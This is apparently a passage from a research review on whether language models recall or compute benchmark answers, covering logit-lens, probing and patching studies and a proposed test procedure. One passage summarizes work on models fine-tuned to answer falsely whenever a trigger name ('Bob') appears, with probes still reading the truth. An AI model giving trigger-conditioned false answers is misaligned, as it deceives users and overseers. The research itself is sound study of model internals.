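In one task, the model adds two numbers between 1000 and 4999. The training set has 40,000 sums, and in 5% of them the researchers replaced the true answer with a random number that differs from it in every digit. For example, one false item gives 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

The other task uses questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data state that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the answer is Helen. Drew is the *bridge entity*, an intermediate value like the 960 in Jack's problem. The training set has 6,400 of these two-hop questions, and 320 of them (5%) are labeled with the wrong person.

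By the end of training, the models answered new questions almost perfectly and also gave nearly all of the false answers they had been trained on. Du and colleagues considered two explanations for how one model can do both:

- **Switching:** the model skips the calculation on a memorized item and looks up the answer.
- **Overriding:** the model calculates on every item, then replaces the result if it has memorized a different answer.

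Some trace of 5485 should appear inside the model before it outputs 7143 if the model overrides, but not if it switches.

### The true answer comes first

The models learned to calculate before they memorized. By step 4,000 of 12,000, the addition model gave the true first digit on nearly all the false items, although it had never seen those true answers. The false answers began to replace them only after step 5,000.

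Du and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the fully trained model at the equals sign, where it has to produce the first digit of the answer. These are the approximate results for the false items:

| Digit that the lens ranks highest | Layer 2 | Layer 3 (final) |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of the true sum | 50% | 0% |
| First digit of the memorized answer | 10% | 100% |

For 3012 + 2473, this would mean a 5 at layer 2 and a 7 at layer 3. The 10% is no better than chance, so the memorized answer seems to appear only at the end.

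The lens may be showing only a partial sum, since adding just the two leading digits, without any carry, gives the right first digit about 50% of the time. Even a partial sum is evidence against pure switching, because it means the model was still computing on an item whose answer it had memorized.

When the prompt included the true first digit, so that it read "3012 + 2473 = 5", the model also nearly always produced the rest of the true answer.

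For the two-hop questions, Du and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the true answer from the hidden states on false items. At layer 5, its accuracy was over 30%, compared with 5% for guessing. The probe was trained on only 256 items and tested on 64, so 30% is about 19 questions. The probe may also have worked out some of these answers itself. Each combination of bridge entity and second relation occurs in 20 of the 8,000 questions, so the probe could have learned some combinations from its training items.

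The addition result also held in a larger model. Du and colleagues reset the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained it on the same kind of sums, and again saw the true digit appear first and the false one later.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can recover the correct result from inside a model even when the model makes an ordinary arithmetic error. Finding the correct answer inside a model that outputs a wrong one is therefore not, by itself, a sign of memorization.

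### Recall that depends on the calculation

A model that overrides its calculation with a memorized answer could still keep the two separate. To test this, Du and colleagues removed the bridge entity from the hidden states. They trained a probe to read it, deleted the directions that the probe used, and repeated this until new probes were right less than 10% of the time. Removing the bridge entity made the memorized answers substantially less likely, especially at layer 2, even though the model could in principle go straight from the question to a memorized answer without it. The effect on correctly computed answers was larger.

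So the model partly uses the calculation to retrieve the memorized answer, rather than simply replacing a finished calculation with it. The researchers also mapped the connections that mattered most for each process, and those used for calculation were largely a subset of those used for recall.

The attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, gave similar results. In the two-hop model, four heads performed most of the computation. One attended to the person in the question, two to the first relation and one to the second relation. Disabling these heads badly damaged the model's answers to new questions but affected its memorized answers less.

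In the addition model, the heads that attended to the thousands digits mattered most for getting the first digit of a new sum right. Recall depended about equally on these heads and on the heads that attended to the hundreds digits. This makes sense because the thousands digits nearly determine the first digit of a sum, but many sums have the same thousands digits. Du and colleagues conclude that a memorized answer is spread over many inputs and intermediate results rather than stored under a single key. However, a lookup that tolerates partial matches might behave in much the same way.

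Du and colleagues also found individual neurons that helped produce the false answers. One was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorized 3536 + 4028 = 6108. The true sum, 7564, is in the neuron's second range, but the neuron's activity on this item fell from 2.07 in an early version of the model to 0.18 in the final one. Its general pattern on other sums stayed the same. They call this an "outlier heuristic", a small exception to a pattern that otherwise still supports addition.

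To test whether such exceptions cause the recall, they ran the final model with neuron activity copied from the early version, one layer at a time. Copying activity in the higher layers sharply reduced recall of the false answers but hardly affected new sums.

### A rule hidden under 80% false answers

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested much higher rates of false answers. Their task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained simple two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with up to 80% of the answers false, and tested the networks on pairs left out of training.

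At high noise, the networks did badly on new pairs. To find out whether they had still learned the rule, Liu and Lu used a known solution for a similar network trained on clean data. In that solution, each neuron's weights form waves over the numbers from 0 to 112:

u_i = λ cos(2πωi/113 + φ_a)

v_j = λ cos(2πωj/113 + φ_b)

w_k = λ cos(2πωk/113 + φ_c), with φ_a + φ_b = φ_c

Here i and j are the two inputs, k is a possible answer, ω is the neuron's frequency, and each φ shifts a wave sideways. The neuron squares u_i + v_j, which produces a wave that depends on i + j. Across many neurons, these waves line up with w_k only when k is the correct answer.

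Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron of their own networks. This made accuracy on new pairs nearly perfect, even for networks trained with 80% false answers. The other frequencies had accounted for most of the memorization. The weights already contained the rule, but the memorized answers had interfered with its output.

In a similar test on a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the final output step raised accuracy on new pairs from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of false answers that the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

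These results are consistent with Du and colleagues' conclusion that a model can keep a working rule alongside memorized exceptions, and that the two are entangled. When Liu and Lu tried to separate them by selecting whole neurons, the gain was much smaller. But they did not check whether the true answer was readable on individual memorized items, so their study is weaker evidence that the calculation runs on those items.

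The two studies differ on the order of learning. Liu and Lu's networks fitted the false answers slightly faster than the true ones at the start, and became accurate on new pairs only much later. Liu and Lu attribute the early difference partly to training on the whole dataset at every step, and expect it to shrink or disappear with small batches.

### What 960 would show on a public item

On a public benchmark, the memorized answer is normally correct, so recall and computation both give 160 for Jack's problem. Du and colleagues could see the override in their addition model because the memorized and computed answers conflicted. Without that conflict, if the model still computes a *final answer* when it recalls one, the computed answer can't be detected separately.

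The *intermediate value*, 960, could still be seen separately because it differs from the answer, 160. Finding it would be evidence that the model did part of the calculation, but not that the answer came from that calculation. The two-hop models used the bridge entity even when they went on to give a memorized false answer. By analogy, a model could multiply 12 by 80 and still get 160 from memory.

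Removing the 960 would not distinguish computation from recall either. If 160 then became less likely, the model might have been computing it from the 960 or using the 960 to retrieve a memorized answer. Replacing 960 with 1350 is still the better test, because disrupting recall would not be expected to produce 225.

The same model could also pass a variant with changed numbers, where no memorized answer replaces the computed one. Du and colleagues suggest that small changes to a question disrupt recall so easily because the computed answer is already there when the memorized one fails to appear.

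### Answers memorized before the skill

A model may see a benchmark problem long before it can solve others like it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) showed that a small network can fit its training data and only much later start to answer new questions correctly. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues studied grokking on two-hop questions with true answers, which makes their experiment closer to a real benchmark. In "Barack's wife is born in", for example, the answer is 1964 and the bridge entity is Michelle. Their eight-layer transformer got over 99% of its training questions right after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it got at most 9.2% of new questions right, so it must have memorized most of the training answers. It became almost perfect on new questions only after about 50 times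 as many steps.

Michelle could be decoded with the logit lens at the word "wife" throughout this later period. But at the start, when the model still relied on memorized answers, replacing the hidden state that contained Michelle seldom changed the answer, so the model was hardly using this intermediate value.

Michelle was readable from the hidden state at "wife" because that state depends only on "Barack" and "wife", and those two words are a complete question elsewhere in the training data. The model therefore retrieves Michelle whatever comes next. Similarly, once a model has read in Jack's problem that a stack is 12 inches thick with 80 pages to the inch, it may work out the total number of pages before it reaches the question.

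Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found the same separation with a stricter test. While their model was still memorizing, they could read the bridge entity correctly with the logit lens 92.1% of the time. They then copied the hidden state that should contain the bridge entity into the model's run on a different two-hop question. If the state contains Michelle and the other question is about someone's employer, a model that uses the state should name Michelle's employer. This almost never worked while the model was memorizing, but it worked once the model could answer new questions.

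The order of learning seems to affect how the model uses an intermediate value. In Du and colleagues' models, which learned the skill first, recall partly depended on the bridge entity. In the other two studies, where memorization came first, the bridge entity had little influence on the answer. The bridge entity was detectable in all three studies, so detecting it doesn't show how much the answer depends on it.

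A model can also lack the expected intermediate result even though it has not memorized the answer. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer that did well on new two-hop questions, although the correct bridge entity did not appear in its middle layers. The model was poor at combining facts it learned later, so it had probably not learned a general method, but it had not memorized the answers to those questions either.

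Whether an answer is true also affects how likely a model is to memorize it. Training mostly corrects errors, so if a model can already compute 160, training does little to make it memorize 160 as well. A false answer pushes the model to memorize it however well the model can add. On a real benchmark, the memorized answers that raise a model's score are probably mainly for problems it could not solve when it saw them, so there may be no correct calculation for those answers to override.

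### Evidence from larger models

Larger models can also represent the correct answer internally while outputting a false one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes in the middle layers could usually still read the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, where AUROC measures how well a probe ranks true answers above false ones. The models had learned one general rule for when to be wrong rather than thousands of separate answers, so the result is only a partial analogy for a memorized answer overriding a computed one.

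*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong et al., 2025) provides the closest evidence that models switch between reasoning and recall. It reports that reasoning directions control which of the two a model does. However, the paper defines memorization as reasoning that generalizes poorly. A model could fit that definition on a problem it had never seen, so the result does not show that a model stops calculating when it has memorized the answer.

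Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on five copies of 657 GSM8K test problems with their correct answers, mixed with general instructions. They then replaced the activity of about 5,000 neurons, just over 1% of the total, with that of the original model. The table shows accuracy on the leaked problems.

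| Model | Original | After training on the problems | With neurons replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 18.5% | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0% | 88.7% | 45.6% |

The replacement removed most of the gain from memorization and left the models slightly better than before training. A version of LLaMA2-7B trained on the GSM8K training split, which did not contain these problems, scored 28.5% with the same neurons replaced. Zhu and colleagues had chosen neurons whose replacement hurt contaminated models but not clean ones, so this selection produced some of the pattern. But replacing the same neurons also cut a contaminated model's accuracy on a different benchmark, MAWPS, from 83.2% to 38.5%.

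The models evidently could still solve problems after the memorization. This fits both overriding and switching, since the calculation could have been running all along or the model might have fallen back on it when lookup failed. The models also wrote out full responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens inside a model that answers directly.

In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to the digits at the start of the answer to see when the answer appears, and trained a classifier to tell contaminated problems from clean ones. They counted a problem as contaminated if it came from MATH-500 or an older AIME competition and the model could complete its text exactly. The models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers on contaminated problems than on clean ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the classifier flagged 89.4% of the contaminated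 problems and 5.6% of the clean ones. But the clean problems came from other benchmarks, so differences in difficulty or in typical answers could explain much of the result.

A better comparison used the same problems before and after fine-tuning on them. In the strongest version, the model could complete 78.5% of the problem texts exactly after fine-tuning, up from 17.8%, and the classifier flagged 45.1%, up from 2.2%. This is evidence that training on a problem changes how the model produces its answer, although fine-tuning on other problems might have had some of the same effect.

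Early answers seem to conflict with Du and colleagues' results, where the memorized digit appeared only in the last layer. The difference could arise because their memorized answer was false and had to displace the correct one. When the memorized answer is correct, recall and calculation lead to the same digit, which could therefore appear sooner. An early answer could equally mean that the model skipped the calculation. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases because it tracks only the digits of the final answer.

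## Combining changed numbers and internal evidence on a single item

Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether a model can compute that kind of answer, while looking for intermediate values inside the model tests whether it did a calculation on the original problem. Each result is ambiguous by itself, so it makes sense to run both tests on the same public items. No study found so far has done this.

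### The closest studies

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math Reasoning*, came closest to combining changed numbers and internal evidence on a single item. They studied Llama-3.3-70B on GSM-Symbolic, the set of GSM8K variants with changed numbers. The model solved 24.1% of the variants when it answered directly and 95.0% when it wrote out its steps.

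For the correct direct answers, they probed the hidden state just before the answer in each of the 80 layers. Names and other story words stopped being readable at layer 22. The numbers from the question became readable at layer 40, with 77% accuracy, and accuracy for the final answer reached 93% by the last layer. Cheng and colleagues had found a similar order on one-step problems.

But the probes did not test for intermediate values. One GSM8K problem is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. On a problem like this, the probes tested for the numbers in the question, the operations and the answer, 18, but not for the 9 eggs that Janet sells.

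Qu and Gomes also copied the hidden state before the answer from one variant into another that differed only in its numbers. From layer 40 onward, this sharply lowered the probability of the second variant's correct answer. They did not report whether the first variant's answer became more likely. This omission matters for detecting recall because a patch that merely disrupted a memorized 160 would also make 160 less likely.

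The study repeated the probing on SVAMP, a public set of easier problems, and on 3,282 versions of those problems with different numbers. The changed versions helped show that the probes were not just detecting each problem's topic. The study did not test whether the model had memorized any of the original problems.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence that patching can be informative about single items. The researchers ran 13 models on arithmetic problems with a flipped sign, then restored selected units to their activity on the original problem. The models tended to answer correctly on the items where this patch most restored their preference for the original answer. It would therefore be unusual for a correct, computed answer to hardly respond to the patch, although the study did not test recalled answers.

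The table compares the studies that come closest to a combined test.

| Study | Models | Items | Direct answers? | Recall | Read inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math, Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K and MATH, with number-changed variants | Yes | Exposure known, recall inferred from accuracy | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | Three R1 distilled models | MGSM, with one-number edits | Yes | Inferred when the old answer returned | First token of the answer, on originals only |
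| Yan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500, MinervaMath | Mostly written steps | Inferred from answers that went from wrong to right | Answer token |
| He and colleagues, *LogitTrace* | Four 7B and 8B models | MATH-500, AIME | Read where the answer begins | Inferred from text completion, plus known exposure after fine-tuning | Answer digits |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 | New short word problems | Yes | Very unlikely | Operation, operands, result |
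| Merin | Qwen2.5-7B | Generated two-step sums | Yes | Very unlikely for a particular problem | Operands, sub-answer |
| Du and colleagues | Small transformers | Sums and two-hop questions, some with false answers | Yes | Known | True answer, bridge entity |
| Qu and Gomes | Llama-3.3-70B | GSM-Symbolic, SVAMP | Both | Not tested | Operations, operands, answer |

The studies that looked for an intermediate value all used problems the researchers had generated. On public benchmarks, researchers looked mainly for the final answer, which both recall and computation produce.

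### How much variants reveal about one item

Suppose DeepSeek-Math gives a correct direct answer to a MATH problem. The earlier estimate was that it recalls about 21% of these answers. Let r be its accuracy on variants of this particular problem, and assume that it would compute the original with the same probability. If recall always gives the right answer, then

P(recalled, given a correct answer) = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.79r)

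The numerator is the chance that the model recalls the answer. The second term in the denominator is the chance that it does not recall the answer but computes it correctly.

| Accuracy on variants, r | Probability that the original was recalled |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 1.00 | 0.21 |

These figures are hypothetical. They show that failed variants can make recall much more likely, but solved variants leave its probability close to the initial 21%.

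The accuracy has to be measured on variants of the same problem, because it can differ greatly between problems. In the study by Qu and Gomes, Llama-3.3-70B's correct direct answers came from only 75 of the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates, so the model apparently solved no variants of the other 25.

Estimating r for one problem takes many variants. If the model solves 1 of 20, the estimate is 0.05, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.001 to 0.25. The probability of recall could then be from 0.52 to more than 0.99. If the model solves 10 of 200, the interval is about 0.02 to 0.09, and the probability of recall is between about 0.75 and 0.92.

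Testing more variants does not help if the original has easier numbers. Suppose the model solves 5% of the variants but had a 40% chance of computing the original's answer, perhaps because 80 is a round number. The probability that it recalled the answer is then 0.40, not 0.84.

The result also depends on the initial 21%, which is an average for MATH. For a GSM8K problem such as Jack's, the estimated share was 10%, so an r of 0.05 would give 0.69. The share probably varies within a benchmark too. If models mostly memorize answers they cannot compute, 21% is too low for problems with a small r and too high for problems with a large r.

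### Four possible outcomes

For Jack's problem, the researcher would test the model on the variants. As a second piece of evidence, they would train a probe to read the intermediate value, the total of 960 pages, from the model's hidden states on the original problem.

| Variants | 960 on the original | What the result supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Found | The model can compute such answers and probably did part of the calculation here | It recalled 160 while the calculation was running |
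| Solved | Not found | The model can compute such answers | It recalled 160, or computed it without a readable 960 |
| Failed | Found | The model did the first step, then probably recalled 160 | The original has an easier second step |
| Failed | Not found | Recall | A lucky guess, an invalid shortcut or easier numbers |

*Solved and found* is the result that best supports computation, but the probe may be calculating 960 from the inputs itself, or the model may have stored 960 along with a worked solution. The evidence would be stronger if replacing the 960 with 1350 changed the answer to 225.

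A result of *solved and not found* adds almost nothing to what the variants already showed, because a model can solve a problem without carrying a sub-answer forward, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Merin's experiments.

For *failed and found*, the researcher can ask the model for 960 / 6 without the story. If the model cannot do that division, it probably did not compute 160 from the 960. If it can do that division but not the ones in the variants, the change in numbers is enough to explain why it failed the variants.

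*Failed and not found* is the strongest evidence for recall, but an invalid shortcut would give the same result. Detecting such a shortcut requires carefully chosen variants.

### A procedure for Jack's problem

The variants can be used for both tests if each differs from the original in a single number. In a model that gives every digit its own token, changing 12 to 15 changes only one token, so the original and the variant are a minimal pair. Here are three such changes, with the answers that different processes would give. The shortcut is to double the pages per inch, which happens to give the right answer on the original.

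| Change | Correct answer | Recall of the original | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 inches to 15 | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| 80 pages per inch to 90 | 180 | 160 | 180 |
| 6 books to 8 | 120 | 160 | 160 |

If a researcher changed only the thickness, the shortcut would look exactly like recall. Changing the pages per inch separates the two, so the researcher should change each number in turn.

The procedure has five steps:

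1. Make the one-number variants and collect direct answers to them. Changing one digit gives 26 variants with whole-number answers and more than one book. Some are unrealistic or have harder numbers, so further variants may be necessary for a good estimate of r.
2. Record the wrong answers as well as the accuracy. An old answer that returns whichever number changes is better evidence of recall than an assortment of wrong answers.
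3. Copy the hidden state of the changed digit from a variant into the original, one layer at a time. With the 15-inch variant, check whether the answer changes from 160 to 200.
4. Repeat the patch between two variants. For example, copy the 15-inch state into a variant with an 18-inch stack, whose answer should change from 240 to 200. The model is unlikely to have memorized either variant, so this shows how a computed answer responds.
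5. Repeat all of this on new problems and on problems that the researcher has deliberately made a copy of the model memorize.

#### Why the patch should start in a middle layer

Replacing the digit's state in every layer would add almost nothing to the accuracy test. The original and the variant are identical up to the changed digit, so later tokens would receive nearly the same information as if the prompt had contained 15. The 88% to 90% success rate for operand tokens in Merin's experiment came from patches in every layer, so it mostly measures whether the model can solve the resulting problem.

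A patch after one middle layer is more informative. If the researcher replaces the digit's state after layer 16, the model could already have used the 12 to recognize the problem in the first 16 layers. The 15 can affect later tokens only in the remaining layers. If the answer still changes to 200, the model must be using the number in those layers.

The right layer to patch depends on the model and the problem. On Merin's two-step sums, such patches succeeded 40–70% of the time after layer 22 but 1–2% of the time after layer 23. A researcher who patched only at layer 23 could easily mistake a computed answer for a recalled one.

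Patching between variants guards against this mistake. Suppose patching after layer 16 changes the model's answer on the 18-inch variant to 200, but its answer on the original stays at 160. The original answer is then less sensitive to the problem's numbers than the answer to an almost identical problem, which is evidence of recall. If both answers switch at the same layers, the original behaves like a computed item.

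#### Testing the total as well

The operand is a better starting point than the total because the researcher knows where it is. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with derived values. The researchers could read the value carried into a column of an arithmetic problem, but on 64 pairs of problems, patching never produced the complete answer expected from a changed carry. Either the model did not use the carry in that way or the researchers had patched the wrong places, and they could not tell which.

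In Jack's problem, the tokens between the 80 and the 6 could carry the total to the division. To test this, the researcher can replace all their states with those from the 15-inch variant and leave the 12 and the 80 unchanged. If the tokens do carry the total, the answer should change from 160 to 200. That change would not prove they hold the total, because a copy of the 15 at those tokens could have the same effect. If the answer stays at 160, the model may have reread the original numbers or recalled the answer.

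#### Planted and fresh items

Fresh items are new problems with the same structure as Jack's problem and numbers of similar difficulty. When the model answers one correctly, it should have computed the answer. If the procedure often classifies these correct answers as recalled, it has too many false positives to be useful on Jack's problem.

To create planted items, the researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on other new problems and their answers, without worked solutions. Some of these answers should be correct, as they usually are on a benchmark. Others should be false, because when the model repeats a false answer from training, that directly reveals recall.

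For example, a stack of 7 books might be 14 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch. The correct answer is an average of 180 pages per book, but the researcher trains the copy to answer 250. If the copy answers 250, the researcher knows that it recalled the answer and can check whether the patching test detects this.

Detection depends on how strongly the model was trained on the problems. In He and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment for *LogitTrace*, the version with the fewest trainable weights completed 27.2% of the problem texts exactly, and the detector flagged 14.9% of the problems, a third of its rate for the strongest version. A test that works only on heavily trained items may miss a benchmark problem that appeared a few times among trillions of other training tokens.

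The controls also let us combine the two kinds of evidence numerically. If, for example, the old answer survived the middle-layer patch on 80% of planted items and 10% of fresh ones, survival would be eight times as likely for a recalled answer as for a computed one. For a problem with r = 0.9, survival would then raise the probability of recall from 0.23 to 0.70, while a switch to the new answer would lower it to 0.06.

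These rates are invented, and the calculation works only if the controls resemble the public item. Since the model can solve most variants of this item, the planted items should also be problems it could solve before fine-tuning. Otherwise, the test would measure recall on problems whose answers the model could not work out.

### When a changed number breaks recall

The main difficulty is that changing an operand can also change whether the model recalls or computes its answer. It might recall 160 for the original problem, but fail to recognize the version with a 15-inch stack and compute 200 instead. The switch from 160 to 200 would then wrongly suggest that the model had computed the original answer too.

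This could realistically happen, because the models that Du and colleagues trained kept calculating even on items for which they had memorized a false answer. Such a model could give the correct new answer on every memorized item after a small change to the numbers.

Patching in a middle layer reduces the problem, because the model can process the original numbers before the change. The patch could still interrupt recall if the model's later layers also use those numbers to retrieve the memorized answer.

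The planted false answers show how often this happens. In the 14-inch example, changing the 90 to 70 makes the correct answer 140. If the copy normally outputs 250 but outputs 140 after the patch, the change has disrupted recall and the copy is computing its answer instead.

If most planted items switch in this way, the test cannot show whether the answer to Jack's problem was recalled. Suppose the old answer survives on 15% of planted items and 10% of fresh ones. For a problem with r = 0.9, where the probability of recall starts at 0.23, survival would raise it only to 0.31 and a switch would lower it only to 0.22.

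Even if the test works on false answers, it may fail on correct ones. A memorized 250 has to override the computed 180, while a memorized 160 on Jack's problem matches the computed answer, so the model may store or retrieve the two differently. Planting correct answers avoids this mismatch, but if the model could already solve the problem, the researcher again cannot tell whether it recalled the answer or computed it.

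Another approach would leave the question unchanged and disable part of the calculation. Qu and Gomes identified 297 attention heads that seem to help Llama-3.3-70B plan its operations. Switching them off cut accuracy from 100% to 2% on variants that the model had solved, while switching off 297 random heads in other layers left it at 98%.

In one of these problems, fog takes 398 minutes to cover 3 miles of a city, and the task is to find how long it takes to cover all 42 miles. The model normally gave the correct answer, 5,572 minutes. With the planning heads turned off, it answered 398.

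These experiments used written steps, so a researcher would first have to find the heads that matter for direct answers. If switching off those heads made the model fail Jack's variants but still answer 160 to the original question, recall would be a good explanation. The original question keeps its numbers, so no changed number could have triggered a new calculation. If the model no longer answered 160 either, the result would be inconclusive, because recall may depend on parts of the calculation.
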